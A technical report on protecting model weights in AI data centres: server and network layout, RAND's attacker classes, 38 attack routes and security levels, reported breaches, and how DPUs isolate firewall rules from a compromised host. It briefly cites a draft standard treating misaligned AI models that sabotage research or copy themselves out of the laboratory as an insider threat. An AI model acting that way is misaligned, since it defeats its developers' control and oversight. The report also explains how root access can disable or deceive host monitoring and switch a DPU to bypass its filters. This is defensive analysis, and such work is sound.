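# Securing AI factories: hardware isolation and the theft of model weights

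## What an AI factory contains and where the model weights are

An AI factory is a large data centre built to train and run artificial intelligence models. The name comes from NVIDIA, the American company whose processors fill many of these buildings, and others in the industry now use it. The most valuable contents are model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Weights can be copied like any other data, and anyone who has a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it. Protecting a factory therefore largely means controlling which people and programs can read or change certain files. Hardware isolation is a family of defences that moves this control from a server's main processor to a separate processor in the same machine. It is meant to keep the control working after an intruder has broken into the server.

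AI factories can be very large. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports an estimate by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that the Project Rainier site, which Anthropic and Amazon run in Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts. A model's weights occupy only a tiny part of such a site. The running example here is a model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Its weights fill 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a single consumer hard drive. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives a similar size, 1.1 trillion parameters, for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released openly.

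### The compute node

A factory consists of thousands of near-identical servers, called nodes. NVIDIA's DGX B300 is typical. Its host, meaning the main processor, its operating system and its programs, has two Intel Xeon chips and 2 terabytes (TB) of memory and runs a version of Linux. The host reads files, schedules work and sends data to eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the accelerators that do the model's arithmetic. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory. The eight GPUs together have 2.3 TB, enough for two copies of the example model. Eight solid-state drives, with about 31 TB in total, store data the node has recently used or will soon need.

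Eight network cards connect the GPUs to those of other nodes. Two more cards connect the node to storage and to the outside. These are data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processor, memory and operating system, which can handle networking, storage and security for the host. The node also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that lets operators control the machine remotely, including using its keyboard and screen and attaching storage to it. The BMC does not need the host, so it still runs when fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work and the server cannot start.

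So the box that looks like one computer contains at least four, each with its own software: the host, the BMC and two DPUs.

Newer designs pack the same parts more tightly. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, the GB200 rack has 18 thin servers called compute trays, each with two main processors and four GPUs, and switches that connect all 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them as one large accelerator. Each tray still has its own operating system, DPUs and BMC. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 1,152 GB of GPU memory for a next-generation tray, so one tray can hold the whole example model with little room left.

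### The networks

A node connects to several networks, which differ in the traffic they carry and in who has a legitimate reason to use them. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes them for the DGX SuperPOD, the company's reference design for clusters of these servers.

The accelerator fabric, or compute fabric, links GPUs in different nodes. A large training run splits one model across many machines, and the GPUs exchange partial results over this fabric at every step. The storage network connects nodes to the shared file systems that hold training data and weights. A front-end network, which NVIDIA calls the in-band management network, carries most other traffic. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists node set-up, data movement and internet access among this network's uses. Storage and front-end traffic share one set of Ethernet switches and enter the node through the DPUs. Traffic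 between GPUs in different nodes uses the other network cards, so a filter on the DPUs' ports covers only some of the routes out of a node.

The out-of-band management network connects the BMCs, including a separate BMC on each DPU, as well as switches and power equipment. NVIDIA notes that ordinary users have no reason to reach these ports. It describes the network as physically and logically isolated, but in the same document lists it among the virtual networks that share physical Ethernet equipment. Some of the separation therefore depends on how operators configure the switches.

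A terabyte takes little time to transfer at the rated speeds of the DGX B300's ports. Each time below is 8,000 gigabits (one terabyte) divided by the speed of one port.

| Port | What it connects to | Rated speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU network card | Accelerator fabric | 800 Gb/s | 10 seconds |
| DPU | Storage and front-end networks | 400 Gb/s | 20 seconds |
| Host management port | Operators' network | 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes |
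| BMC port | Out-of-band network | 1 Gb/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |

Ordinary software for loading models falls far short of the faster figures. *FlashBoot* (2026) measured standard loaders on a current NVIDIA rack and found the connection idle more than 97 percent of the time, because the loaders move the model in many small pieces and each piece adds a fixed overhead. A plain copy of large files would avoid much of that overhead, but it would still need a destination that could accept data that quickly.

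### The life of a set of weights

Weights take up the most space during training. In the usual method, the GPUs compute with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter. The optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights after each step, also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy and two running averages used for the next adjustment, which together add 12 bytes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a full snapshot of training at 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the example model. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, at least seven times the size of the 16-bit weights. To run the finished model, a developer can discard everything except the weights and round these to 8 bits, which leaves the 1 TB.

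The training program saves such a snapshot, called a checkpoint, at intervals because hardware fails often. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3 with 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. Each GPU's process writes its own portion, or shard, to remote storage. NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* recommends a write speed of about 141 GB per second for demanding work on 72 nodes, at which a 14 TB checkpoint takes around 100 seconds. To recover faster, some systems also keep recent snapshots in the memory of the same host or a neighbouring one, which puts further copies of the weights in host memory. Han and colleagues propose a design of this kind and tested it on models of up to 40 billion parameters.

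Throughout training, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, and also in host memory whenever a checkpoint passes through it. They may be encrypted on the network. NVIDIA says its Rubin-generation network cards have circuits that encrypt data at high speed, both in transit and in storage, but each operator decides whether to use them.

Large transfers of weights are also routine in a training cluster. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, one group of GPUs updates the weights while another runs the latest version to produce new attempts. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines, the programs that run the model, after every step. Moving the data alone takes about 0.7 seconds per receiving node. Because copies of an entire model normally cross such a cluster's internal network,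 a defender could learn little from the size of a transfer alone.

A finished model is saved to shared storage, where encryption is easiest. The storage system or the drives can encrypt everything they hold, and the DGX B300's cache drives are self-encrypting. This protects the weights if someone steals a drive, but not from a program on the running server, because the drive decrypts whatever the operating system requests. Copies can also end up outside the data centre. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI systems from states, said in the talk *Security* that some developers' weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

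To put a model into service, a node loads the weights from storage into GPU memory. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) compares ways of doing this in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. One common file format goes through host memory first, while other loaders send the data directly to the GPU. Weights that go through host memory tend to stay there, because Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory, called the page cache, in case a program needs them again. An experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this effect. A 16 GB model loaded at about 10 GB per second from both a network file system and local storage, because both reads came from the page cache. When the researchers emptied the cache before each read, the speeds fell to 34.7 MB per second from the network file system and 130 MB per second from local storage. That model was small, but a host with 2 TB of memory has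 room to keep the example model in the same way.

Operators have good reason to keep a copy of the weights in host memory, because it makes the next start faster. *InstantInfer* (2026) timed the start of an engine for a 235-billion-parameter model at 236 seconds, of which loading took 162. However, the copy is unencrypted and stays on the host after loading finishes.

The weights then remain in GPU memory while the model is in service. A request arrives as text over the front-end network, the GPUs use the weights to compute an answer, and the answer goes back out as text. Answering requests never requires the weights to leave the building. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each word (Kimi K2 Thinking uses 32 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters), but the selection changes from word to word, so all the weights must be available. They are normally unencrypted in GPU memory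 also, unless the operator uses confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts and isolates the memory of a running program. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes a version that covers a whole rack.

### Trust boundaries and root access

Security engineers describe a machine like this by its trust boundaries, the lines between parts that must not be able to control one another. One trust boundary is between the host and the DPU. A program on the host may send traffic through the DPU, but it must not be able to change the DPU's rules about where traffic can go.

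The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that only the inference engine on a DGX B300 can read the weights, it includes the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the GPU driver, the container software that keeps programs apart, every program with administrator rights, and the devices' firmware (their built-in software). A serious flaw in any of these can make the claim false. The claim that a stolen cache drive is unreadable depends on much less, mainly the drive's electronics and whatever protects its encryption key.

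Every software check has to start from a hardware component or key that nothing else has checked, called the root of trust. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack, the switch trays that connect the GPUs have an external root of trust (ERoT), a chip outside the main processor that verifies firmware before the processor runs it. A device with a root of trust can offer attestation, a signed statement of its hardware and running software that another party can check. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card supports attestation. A management system could compare the card's signed report with a list of approved firmware and refuse to admit a card that did not match. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that the approved version is free of flaws.

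Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write the host's memory without going through the host's processor. Network cards use it for speed, and when a node fetches weights from storage, the card can place them straight into memory. DMA also lets a DPU inspect a host from outside. A malicious or compromised device could use it to read weights from whatever parts of host memory the machine's settings allow it to access.

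An intruder who gains root access, the rights of the administrator account on a Linux host, can disable or deceive the security software on that host. Such software, which includes firewalls and programs that look for suspicious activity, consists of files and processes that the operating system starts, schedules and supplies with information. Root can stop it. A more careful intruder can leave it running and edit its rules, block its reports, or load code into the kernel that removes the intruder's programs from the list of running programs, so that the software works correctly but on false data. NVIDIA makes this argument for its DPUs, pointing out that conventional protection shares a trust boundary with the system it guards. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument, but it follows from how operating systems work.

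Encrypting storage does not stop an intruder with root access to the host. The host must be able to obtain the decrypted weights to load the model, and root can do anything the loading program can. Root can also read the page cache and, without confidential computing, use the GPU driver to copy data out of GPU memory.

A defence that still works after an attacker gains root access to the host has to run somewhere that root on the host does not control. The baseboard management controller (BMC) meets this condition, but the weights do not normally pass through it. Traffic to storage and the outside world passes through the data processing unit (DPU), so vendors propose moving firewalls, access checks and monitoring there. An intruder on the host could still read the weights in memory, but would then have to get them past the DPU, which the host does not control.

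## Who might steal model weights and how

A filter on the data processing unit (DPU) works against an intruder who has broken into the host and must send the weights out over the network, but other thieves might carry off a drive, bribe an engineer or find a second copy on a laptop. Researchers at RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed experts and looked for a real example of each kind of attack. Later work, including draft standards, starts from their study, and journalists now use its proposed scale to describe a laboratory's defences.

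### Five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into classes by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation, which RAND calls its operational capacity (OC). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Size of one operation | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
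| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million, with help from a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
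| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, for their few highest priorities |

States have a greater advantage over criminals than their larger budgets alone would give them. An intelligence agency reuses the tools it has built, so its next operation costs much less than the same attack would cost a newcomer. It can also intercept communications and give its staff legal protection.

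States also have more zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. RAND reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker's entire budget would buy one of the cheapest, and an OC3 group could not afford the most expensive. A state can collect them in bulk. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to report them to the state before they tell the maker. Zero-days also last, with a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it, according to an earlier RAND study. RAND argues that monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but not one with fifty. A DPU adds one more layer that an attacker with fifty would have to break.

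RAND put insiders and criminal groups in the same class because protecting well against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. An insider may be able to steal weights without having any zero-day exploits.

According to RAND, the leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them. A laboratory would therefore face OC5 only if its models were among a government's top few targets. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for this case in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from an industry task force, and use the same figures of 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. They have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would want to possess or deny to others. They also count misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research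 or copy themselves out of the laboratory, as a distinct form of insider threat.

### The 38 routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine groups. It included a vector if the researchers found a real case, most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or several experts testified to cases that are not public.

Four routes use a software flaw to run the attacker's commands on a machine, and they differ in how widely known the flaw is. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky.

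Another four use someone else's passwords, keys or other credentials. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber purely by deceiving people with tailored messages, and got past the company's second login check the same way. The Lapsus$ group, which included teenagers, used similar methods to reach sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The LastPass attackers later stole credentials too, by installing a program that recorded the employee's typing, and used the password it captured.

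An attacker can also undermine the system that checks credentials, and RAND lists four ways to do this. In the SolarWinds breach, the attackers forged Microsoft login tokens, which gave them access to the victims' cloud accounts. The CIA and German intelligence weakened encryption devices at the manufacturer, Crypto AG, which they secretly owned.

Attackers can bypass the main defences through configuration mistakes, less secure copies of the data, or weaker alternative ways to log in. In 2021 a misconfigured server exposed credentials for internal systems at the company Verkada. For weights, extra copies in host memory or on researchers' laptops may matter more. RAND's experts also worried about "break glass" access, meaning keys that a few people in operations or legal departments hold for emergencies. These keys give access to many systems at once, and some holders know little about security.

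Five routes are specific to AI: flaws in machine-learning software, deliberate tampering with that software before it reaches the laboratory, requests that trick the system around a model into running code, and two ways of copying a model through its answers. RAND included several of these on the experts' judgement alone. The best-known accusation is that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, copied a model through its answers.

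Three more kinds of attack give access to data or networks that should be out of reach. An attacker may get into a network with no outside connection, tap a cable, or use a side channel, a signal such as power consumption or radio emissions that can reveal what a machine is doing. Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on portable drives. It used at least four zero-days, according to RAND.

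The seven physical routes range from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Attackers can go through a supplier's equipment and services, its code, or the information it holds. The thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network. RAND classifies this case as credential theft, although it also began with a supplier, and most real attacks similarly combine several routes.

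The last five depend on people: bribery, extortion, placing an agent in a job, pressure on the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself approves. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked secret files that he had legitimate access to, without being bribed. His disclosures revealed some of the agency's attempts to weaken encryption products.

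### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scores every route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. These eight routes show the range of scores.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
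| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation (imitating a model's answers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

RAND scored attacks against an average technology company with only basic defences, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker a step closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds that a leading laboratory will lose its weights. Each score also describes the most capable attacker in the class, so a 4 for bribery at OC3 may hold for a well-connected criminal group but not for a lone hacker. Multiplying scores along a chain of steps would not give the chance of a complete theft, because an attacker who has managed one step is probably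 better placed for the next.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though its conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six in government security and six in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts with experience at frontier AI companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts first gave estimates, then reviewed tentative scores and suggested changes. Some also debated the scores in workshops. RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages, because many answers were ranges or comments. It overruled an expert only where documented attacks contradicted a claim.

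This method is fairly reliable for ranking common attacks. The experts largely agreed about software flaws, stolen credentials and what the three weaker classes of attacker can do, and there are hundreds of public cases to check their judgments against. The method is much less reliable for attacks by states. Opinions varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human agents and side channels, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So nobody outside a few agencies can compare the scores for such attacks with how often they succeed.

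Some of the table's 190 scores may depend on very few people, because most experts commented on a minority of the routes. Anyone who sees a tentative number before answering is also likely to move towards it. RAND is also inconsistent about how many routes only states can use, giving "about a dozen" in one place and eight in another, while its table shows nine.

The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the routes as likely to change very quickly: the five AI-specific ones, password guessing and social engineering. RAND noted that language models were already automating the writing of deceptive messages aimed at particular people. It also gave several reasons why its scores might be too low and none why they might be too high. The experts also agreed that insiders are a serious risk, although only two of them specialised in insiders.

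### Which routes a DPU can affect

RAND sorts the routes into nine groups, but for hardware isolation, each route's relation to the host matters more. Some routes give the attacker control of a server that can read the weights, but the attacker must then move the weights off that server. Others reach a copy or a signal without going through the host's software. A few need no break-in, because the attacker uses a public service or someone who already has permission. The last two columns count the routes scored 4 or 5, which RAND thinks would succeed more often than not.

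| Relation to the host | Routes | Likely to succeed for OC3 | Likely to succeed for OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross it | 17: software flaws (4), credentials (4), the access control system (4), wrong configuration, flaws in machine-learning software, tampering with that software, requests that trigger code, tampered code from suppliers | 9 | 13 |
| Bypass it | 13: less secure copies, weaker alternative logins, entry to isolated networks, side channels, wiretaps, physical access (7), suppliers' equipment and services | 2 | 10 |
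| Need no break-in | 8: extraction, distillation, suppliers who hold information, human agents and pressure (5) | 2 | 6 |

For criminals and insiders, nine of the 13 likely routes cross the host, so a control that still works after a break-in there addresses most of the problem. For the most capable states, 16 of the 29 likely routes avoid the host or need no break-in, and a better filter on the host's traffic does little to block those routes.

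Several routes could go in a different row. A malicious cable enters through a port but may then control the host, and a supplier's tampered equipment might include the DPU itself. If the four most doubtful cases (those two, weaker logins and isolated networks) all counted as crossing the host, 12 of the 29 routes would still not cross it. Experts also agreed least on the scores for OC5. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of attacker is large enough to remain despite some error.

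Even weights stolen through the host may never pass through a DPU, because the accelerator fabric bypasses it. If an engineer is allowed to copy weights to a storage system, an intruder with the engineer's credentials can do the same, and the DPU's rules will permit the transfer. The intruder can then attack that system, which may have weaker defences. Stolen credentials for managing the DPU would be worse, since they would let the intruder change its rules.

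An insider with permission to use the weights still has to move a very large file, so a DPU may slow or record the attempt, but it offers no protection against an insider who is entitled to approve the transfer. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought nobody can secure weights unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests software interfaces that let researchers work with a model without letting them copy it, which would make the number of people with access matter less.

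### Copying a model's behaviour and stealing research

A competitor can gain much of a model's capability without access to its weights file. In distillation, someone sends the model many requests through its public interface and trains a second model to imitate the answers. Extraction goes further and uses the answers to work out the weights or a close equivalent.

A distilled model is an imitation that is good at the kinds of task its maker asked about, and its maker must pay for the requests and the training. A thief who has the weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND lists only hardware and the model's architecture (its basic layout) as further needs, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

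RAND's experts thought distillation was hard, scoring it 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had improperly copied its models by distillation, and OpenAI added measures to prevent this. OpenAI is an interested party, and one case doesn't establish how likely distillation is to succeed. But if the claim is right, a commercial company did within a year what RAND's panel had thought unlikely even for most state operations.

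Limits on traffic volume do little to stop imitators. An imitator who collected a billion tokens (word fragments of about four or five characters each) would receive less than 5 gigabytes of text, under half a percent of the size of the example model's weights. The text leaves through the service's normal customer connection, so a DPU that checks where traffic goes will let it through. Developers instead look at what customers ask and limit how much each account may ask. Break-ins still matter because, as RAND points out, a thief with an employee's credentials could reset the counters that enforce those limits.

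Research insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, are a third target. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the 2024 one, lists 44 routes by which insights might leak. Unlike weights, an insight may be in code, a document and several people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

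Routes through people therefore matter more. In the 2024 table, bribery and extortion are unlikely to work for the two weakest classes of attacker. Participants in the newer study rated human and other non-technical routes to insights as highly feasible for all five classes. These routes included employees accidentally giving something away at a conference or among friends. The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know all of it. OpenAI had begun to do this in 2024. Babel reports that when the company was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices.

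A DPU cannot stop people from giving away techniques in conversation. Theft of techniques and theft of weights overlap, however, since access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want to protect research, software and model outputs as well as weights, and to stop attackers from altering a model as well as copying it.

### Five security levels

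RAND defined five security levels (SL) to match its classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attacks, a system at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 attacks, and so on. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route the measure blocks.

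SL1 means sensible use of ordinary commercial products. SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere, keeps weights only on servers and encrypts them on the network, but is not designed to stop insiders. SL3 adds protection against them. It restricts who can use the weights, gives those people interfaces that make copying difficult, and requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose everything.

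SL4 requires four layers, with confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits on output. At this level, RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so a firewall that runs as a program on a DPU would not obviously qualify. SL5 requires eight layers and storage on a completely isolated network, except for models in service. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

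The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND wrote these levels as rough benchmarks, not as a standard that a company could pass or fail. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which RAND published on 25 August, comes closer to such a standard for the middle level. It lists 262 controls, adapted from the US government's general catalogue of security controls, to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 routes that RAND considers highly feasible. These differ from the routes in the 2024 table, where 29 have a score above 1 for that class of attacker. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce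 them in stages within six to 12 months.

### Reported thefts and current defences

There is little public evidence of weight theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

The only reported theft from an AI data centre is known second-hand. In April 2025, TIME described a year-long study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They learned from conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from the AI data centre of a leading American technology company. The account does not identify the company, the attackers or the method, and the stolen intellectual property might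 have been weights, code or something else. The report is some evidence that data centres are targets, but it does not show which methods of attack work.

The brothers also cited a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that could let a state steal weights. Staff had reported one on an internal message channel, and it had remained unfixed for months. OpenAI told TIME that it was not clear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated. By then, according to Babel, OpenAI had moved much of its technology to systems without an internet connection and put fingerprint readers on some rooms. To protect weights, it blocked all internet connections except those it had specifically approved. A DPU could enforce such a rule from outside the host.

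In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Greek news site Protothema's account of the report, two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Because RAND's levels are benchmarks, two assessors might place the same company differently. RAND had published its SL3 controls a little over three months before the Financial Times report, so a company that had adopted them at once would still have been within the time RAND allowed.

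Two former US officials supported the rating. Gupta's Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they needed against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories should have to do much more. RAND thanked her among the experts who helped with the 2024 study, so she is not a wholly independent judge of the scale.

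Neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported in the press. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that defence against states needed more investment. It described this as a national security matter on which companies and governments had to work together.

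Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report, according to Gupta, that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against states that use advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to understate its own security, although it loses nothing by doubting its competitors' security. The admission about insiders is more revealing than the one about states, because RAND places insiders in the class that SL3 should stop. By Anthropic's own account, then, the gap begins below the level of foreign intelligence services.

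Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. All of these could slow development of new models. She also thought the companies would need the government's help, including its classified assessments of what foreign attackers can do.

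## How a data processing unit is separated from the server it serves

A rule that blocks every unapproved connection protects model weights only if an intruder on the server cannot change the rule. Operators can put such rules on the data processing unit (DPU) instead of the server. How well this protects the rules from the intruder depends partly on the DPU's chip and partly on a setting that shuts the server out. NVIDIA ships its BlueField DPUs with this setting off.

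### From network card to DPU

Every server has a network interface card (NIC), which moves packets of data between the server's memory and the network. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (Tibbetts, Ibtisum and Puri, 2025) sorts these cards by how much other work they do. A basic card does little more than compute checksums. Cards that run at about 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or more need fixed circuits to do much of the network processing, because the server would otherwise struggle to keep up. A SmartNIC also lets operators program how it processes packets. A data processing unit (DPU) also runs its own operating system, which makes it a small second server on the main server's network connection.

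Vendors and researchers use these names loosely. Intel sells its DPU as an "infrastructure processing unit", and some researchers treat "SmartNIC" and "DPU" as synonyms. Isolation depends less on the name than on who can load programs onto the card. If the host's administrator can load them, an intruder who has gained root access to the host can too.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is also a separate computer, but it manages the server and does not handle its network traffic. The server board has one BMC and each BlueField card has its own, so a server with two DPUs contains three BMCs.

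Cloud companies first built DPUs to save processor time. According to Tibbetts and colleagues, Amazon and others found that about 30 percent of their processor cores were busy with networking, storage and other infrastructure work, so they needed almost 50 percent more servers to do the work customers paid for. Moving these tasks to a separate card also stops them from slowing down the customer's programs. The survey calls this performance isolation and distinguishes it from security isolation. An operator can have performance isolation while the host still has full control of the card.

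### Inside BlueField-3 and BlueField-4

BlueField-3 is the DPU in many current AI servers, including the DGX B300, and BlueField-4 is its successor. The BlueField-3 figures below come from two independent studies, *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The BlueField-4 figures come from a datasheet NVIDIA published in June 2026.

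| Part | BlueField-3 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network engine | ConnectX-7, up to 400 Gb/s | ConnectX-9, up to 800 Gb/s |
| General-purpose processor | 8 to 16 Arm cores | 64 faster Arm cores |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | Up to 128 GB |
| Data path accelerator | 16 small cores, 256 threads | 16 small cores, 256 threads |

The network engine contains an embedded switch, circuits that sort packets according to rules. The Arm cores run Linux and set those rules. On BlueField-3, packets normally bypass the cores but pass through the data path accelerator, which can run small programs on every packet. Other circuits encrypt and decrypt data. The card connects to the host through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. In Wahlgren and colleagues' test servers, this link could carry 31.5 gigabytes per second in each direction. BlueField-4 has a newer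 version of the link and a separate 1 Gb/s port for management.

Suppose a program on the host starts sending a file to another machine while the card is in the mode where its Arm cores control the network engine.

1. The host's network driver tells the card that a packet is waiting, and the card copies the packet out of host memory by direct memory access (DMA).
2. The embedded switch looks for a rule that covers this flow, meaning this particular exchange between two programs. For the first packet it finds none.
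3. The packet goes to the Arm cores, where a program called a virtual switch decides whether to forward or drop it.
4. If the virtual switch allows the flow, it can write a matching rule into the embedded switch. Later packets then leave through the hardware alone.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* calls the route through the Arm cores the slow path and the route through the hardware the fast path. The fast path lets a modest processor control traffic on a very fast connection, but the software may decide whether to allow a flow from its first packet alone. If the virtual switch allows a connection to a storage server and a terabyte follows, the software will not detect the volume unless it also reads the hardware's traffic counters.

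When the server starts, the card blocks all host traffic until the virtual switch has loaded its default rules. Traffic then starts automatically, so an operator who wants a stricter policy has to add it.

A BlueField-4 can appear to the host as a local solid-state drive. When a program reads from this drive, the host's ordinary drive software places a command in a queue. The DPU collects the command, fetches the data from a storage system elsewhere in the building, decrypts it if necessary and writes it into host memory by DMA. The storage system's password and the encryption key can therefore stay on the DPU, where root on the host cannot read them. An intruder on the host can still read any weights the host is allowed to load, but will find it harder to reach anything else on the storage system.

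### Why the host must not administer the DPU

BlueField cards have three operating modes.

| Mode | Arm cores | Can the host's administrator control the card? |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive, so the card works as an ordinary network card | Yes |
| DPU mode, the default on DPU models | Control the network engine and run the virtual switch | Yes |
| Zero-trust mode | Same as in DPU mode | No |

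DPU mode does not fully isolate the card from the host. The host can send data only under rules that the Arm cores set, but NVIDIA classes the host as trusted in this mode, and the host's administrator may update the card's firmware, reset its network interfaces and change its mode. An intruder with root access to the host could therefore switch the card to NIC mode, and after a reset neither the Arm cores nor any firewall on them would run. This is a documented function, so the intruder would not need to exploit a flaw in the card. An unplanned reset might alert the operators. They can also lock the mode setting in advance, but it is unlocked by default.

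Zero-trust mode stops the host from claiming ownership of the network port or writing new firmware to the card. It also blocks the host's access to the hardware counters, a diagnostic tracer, and RShim, an interface for reaching the DPU's console and loading its system software. Operators can apply each restriction separately, so an auditor would have to check which ones are active. The mode can be turned on or off only from the DPU's operating system or BMC, not from the host.

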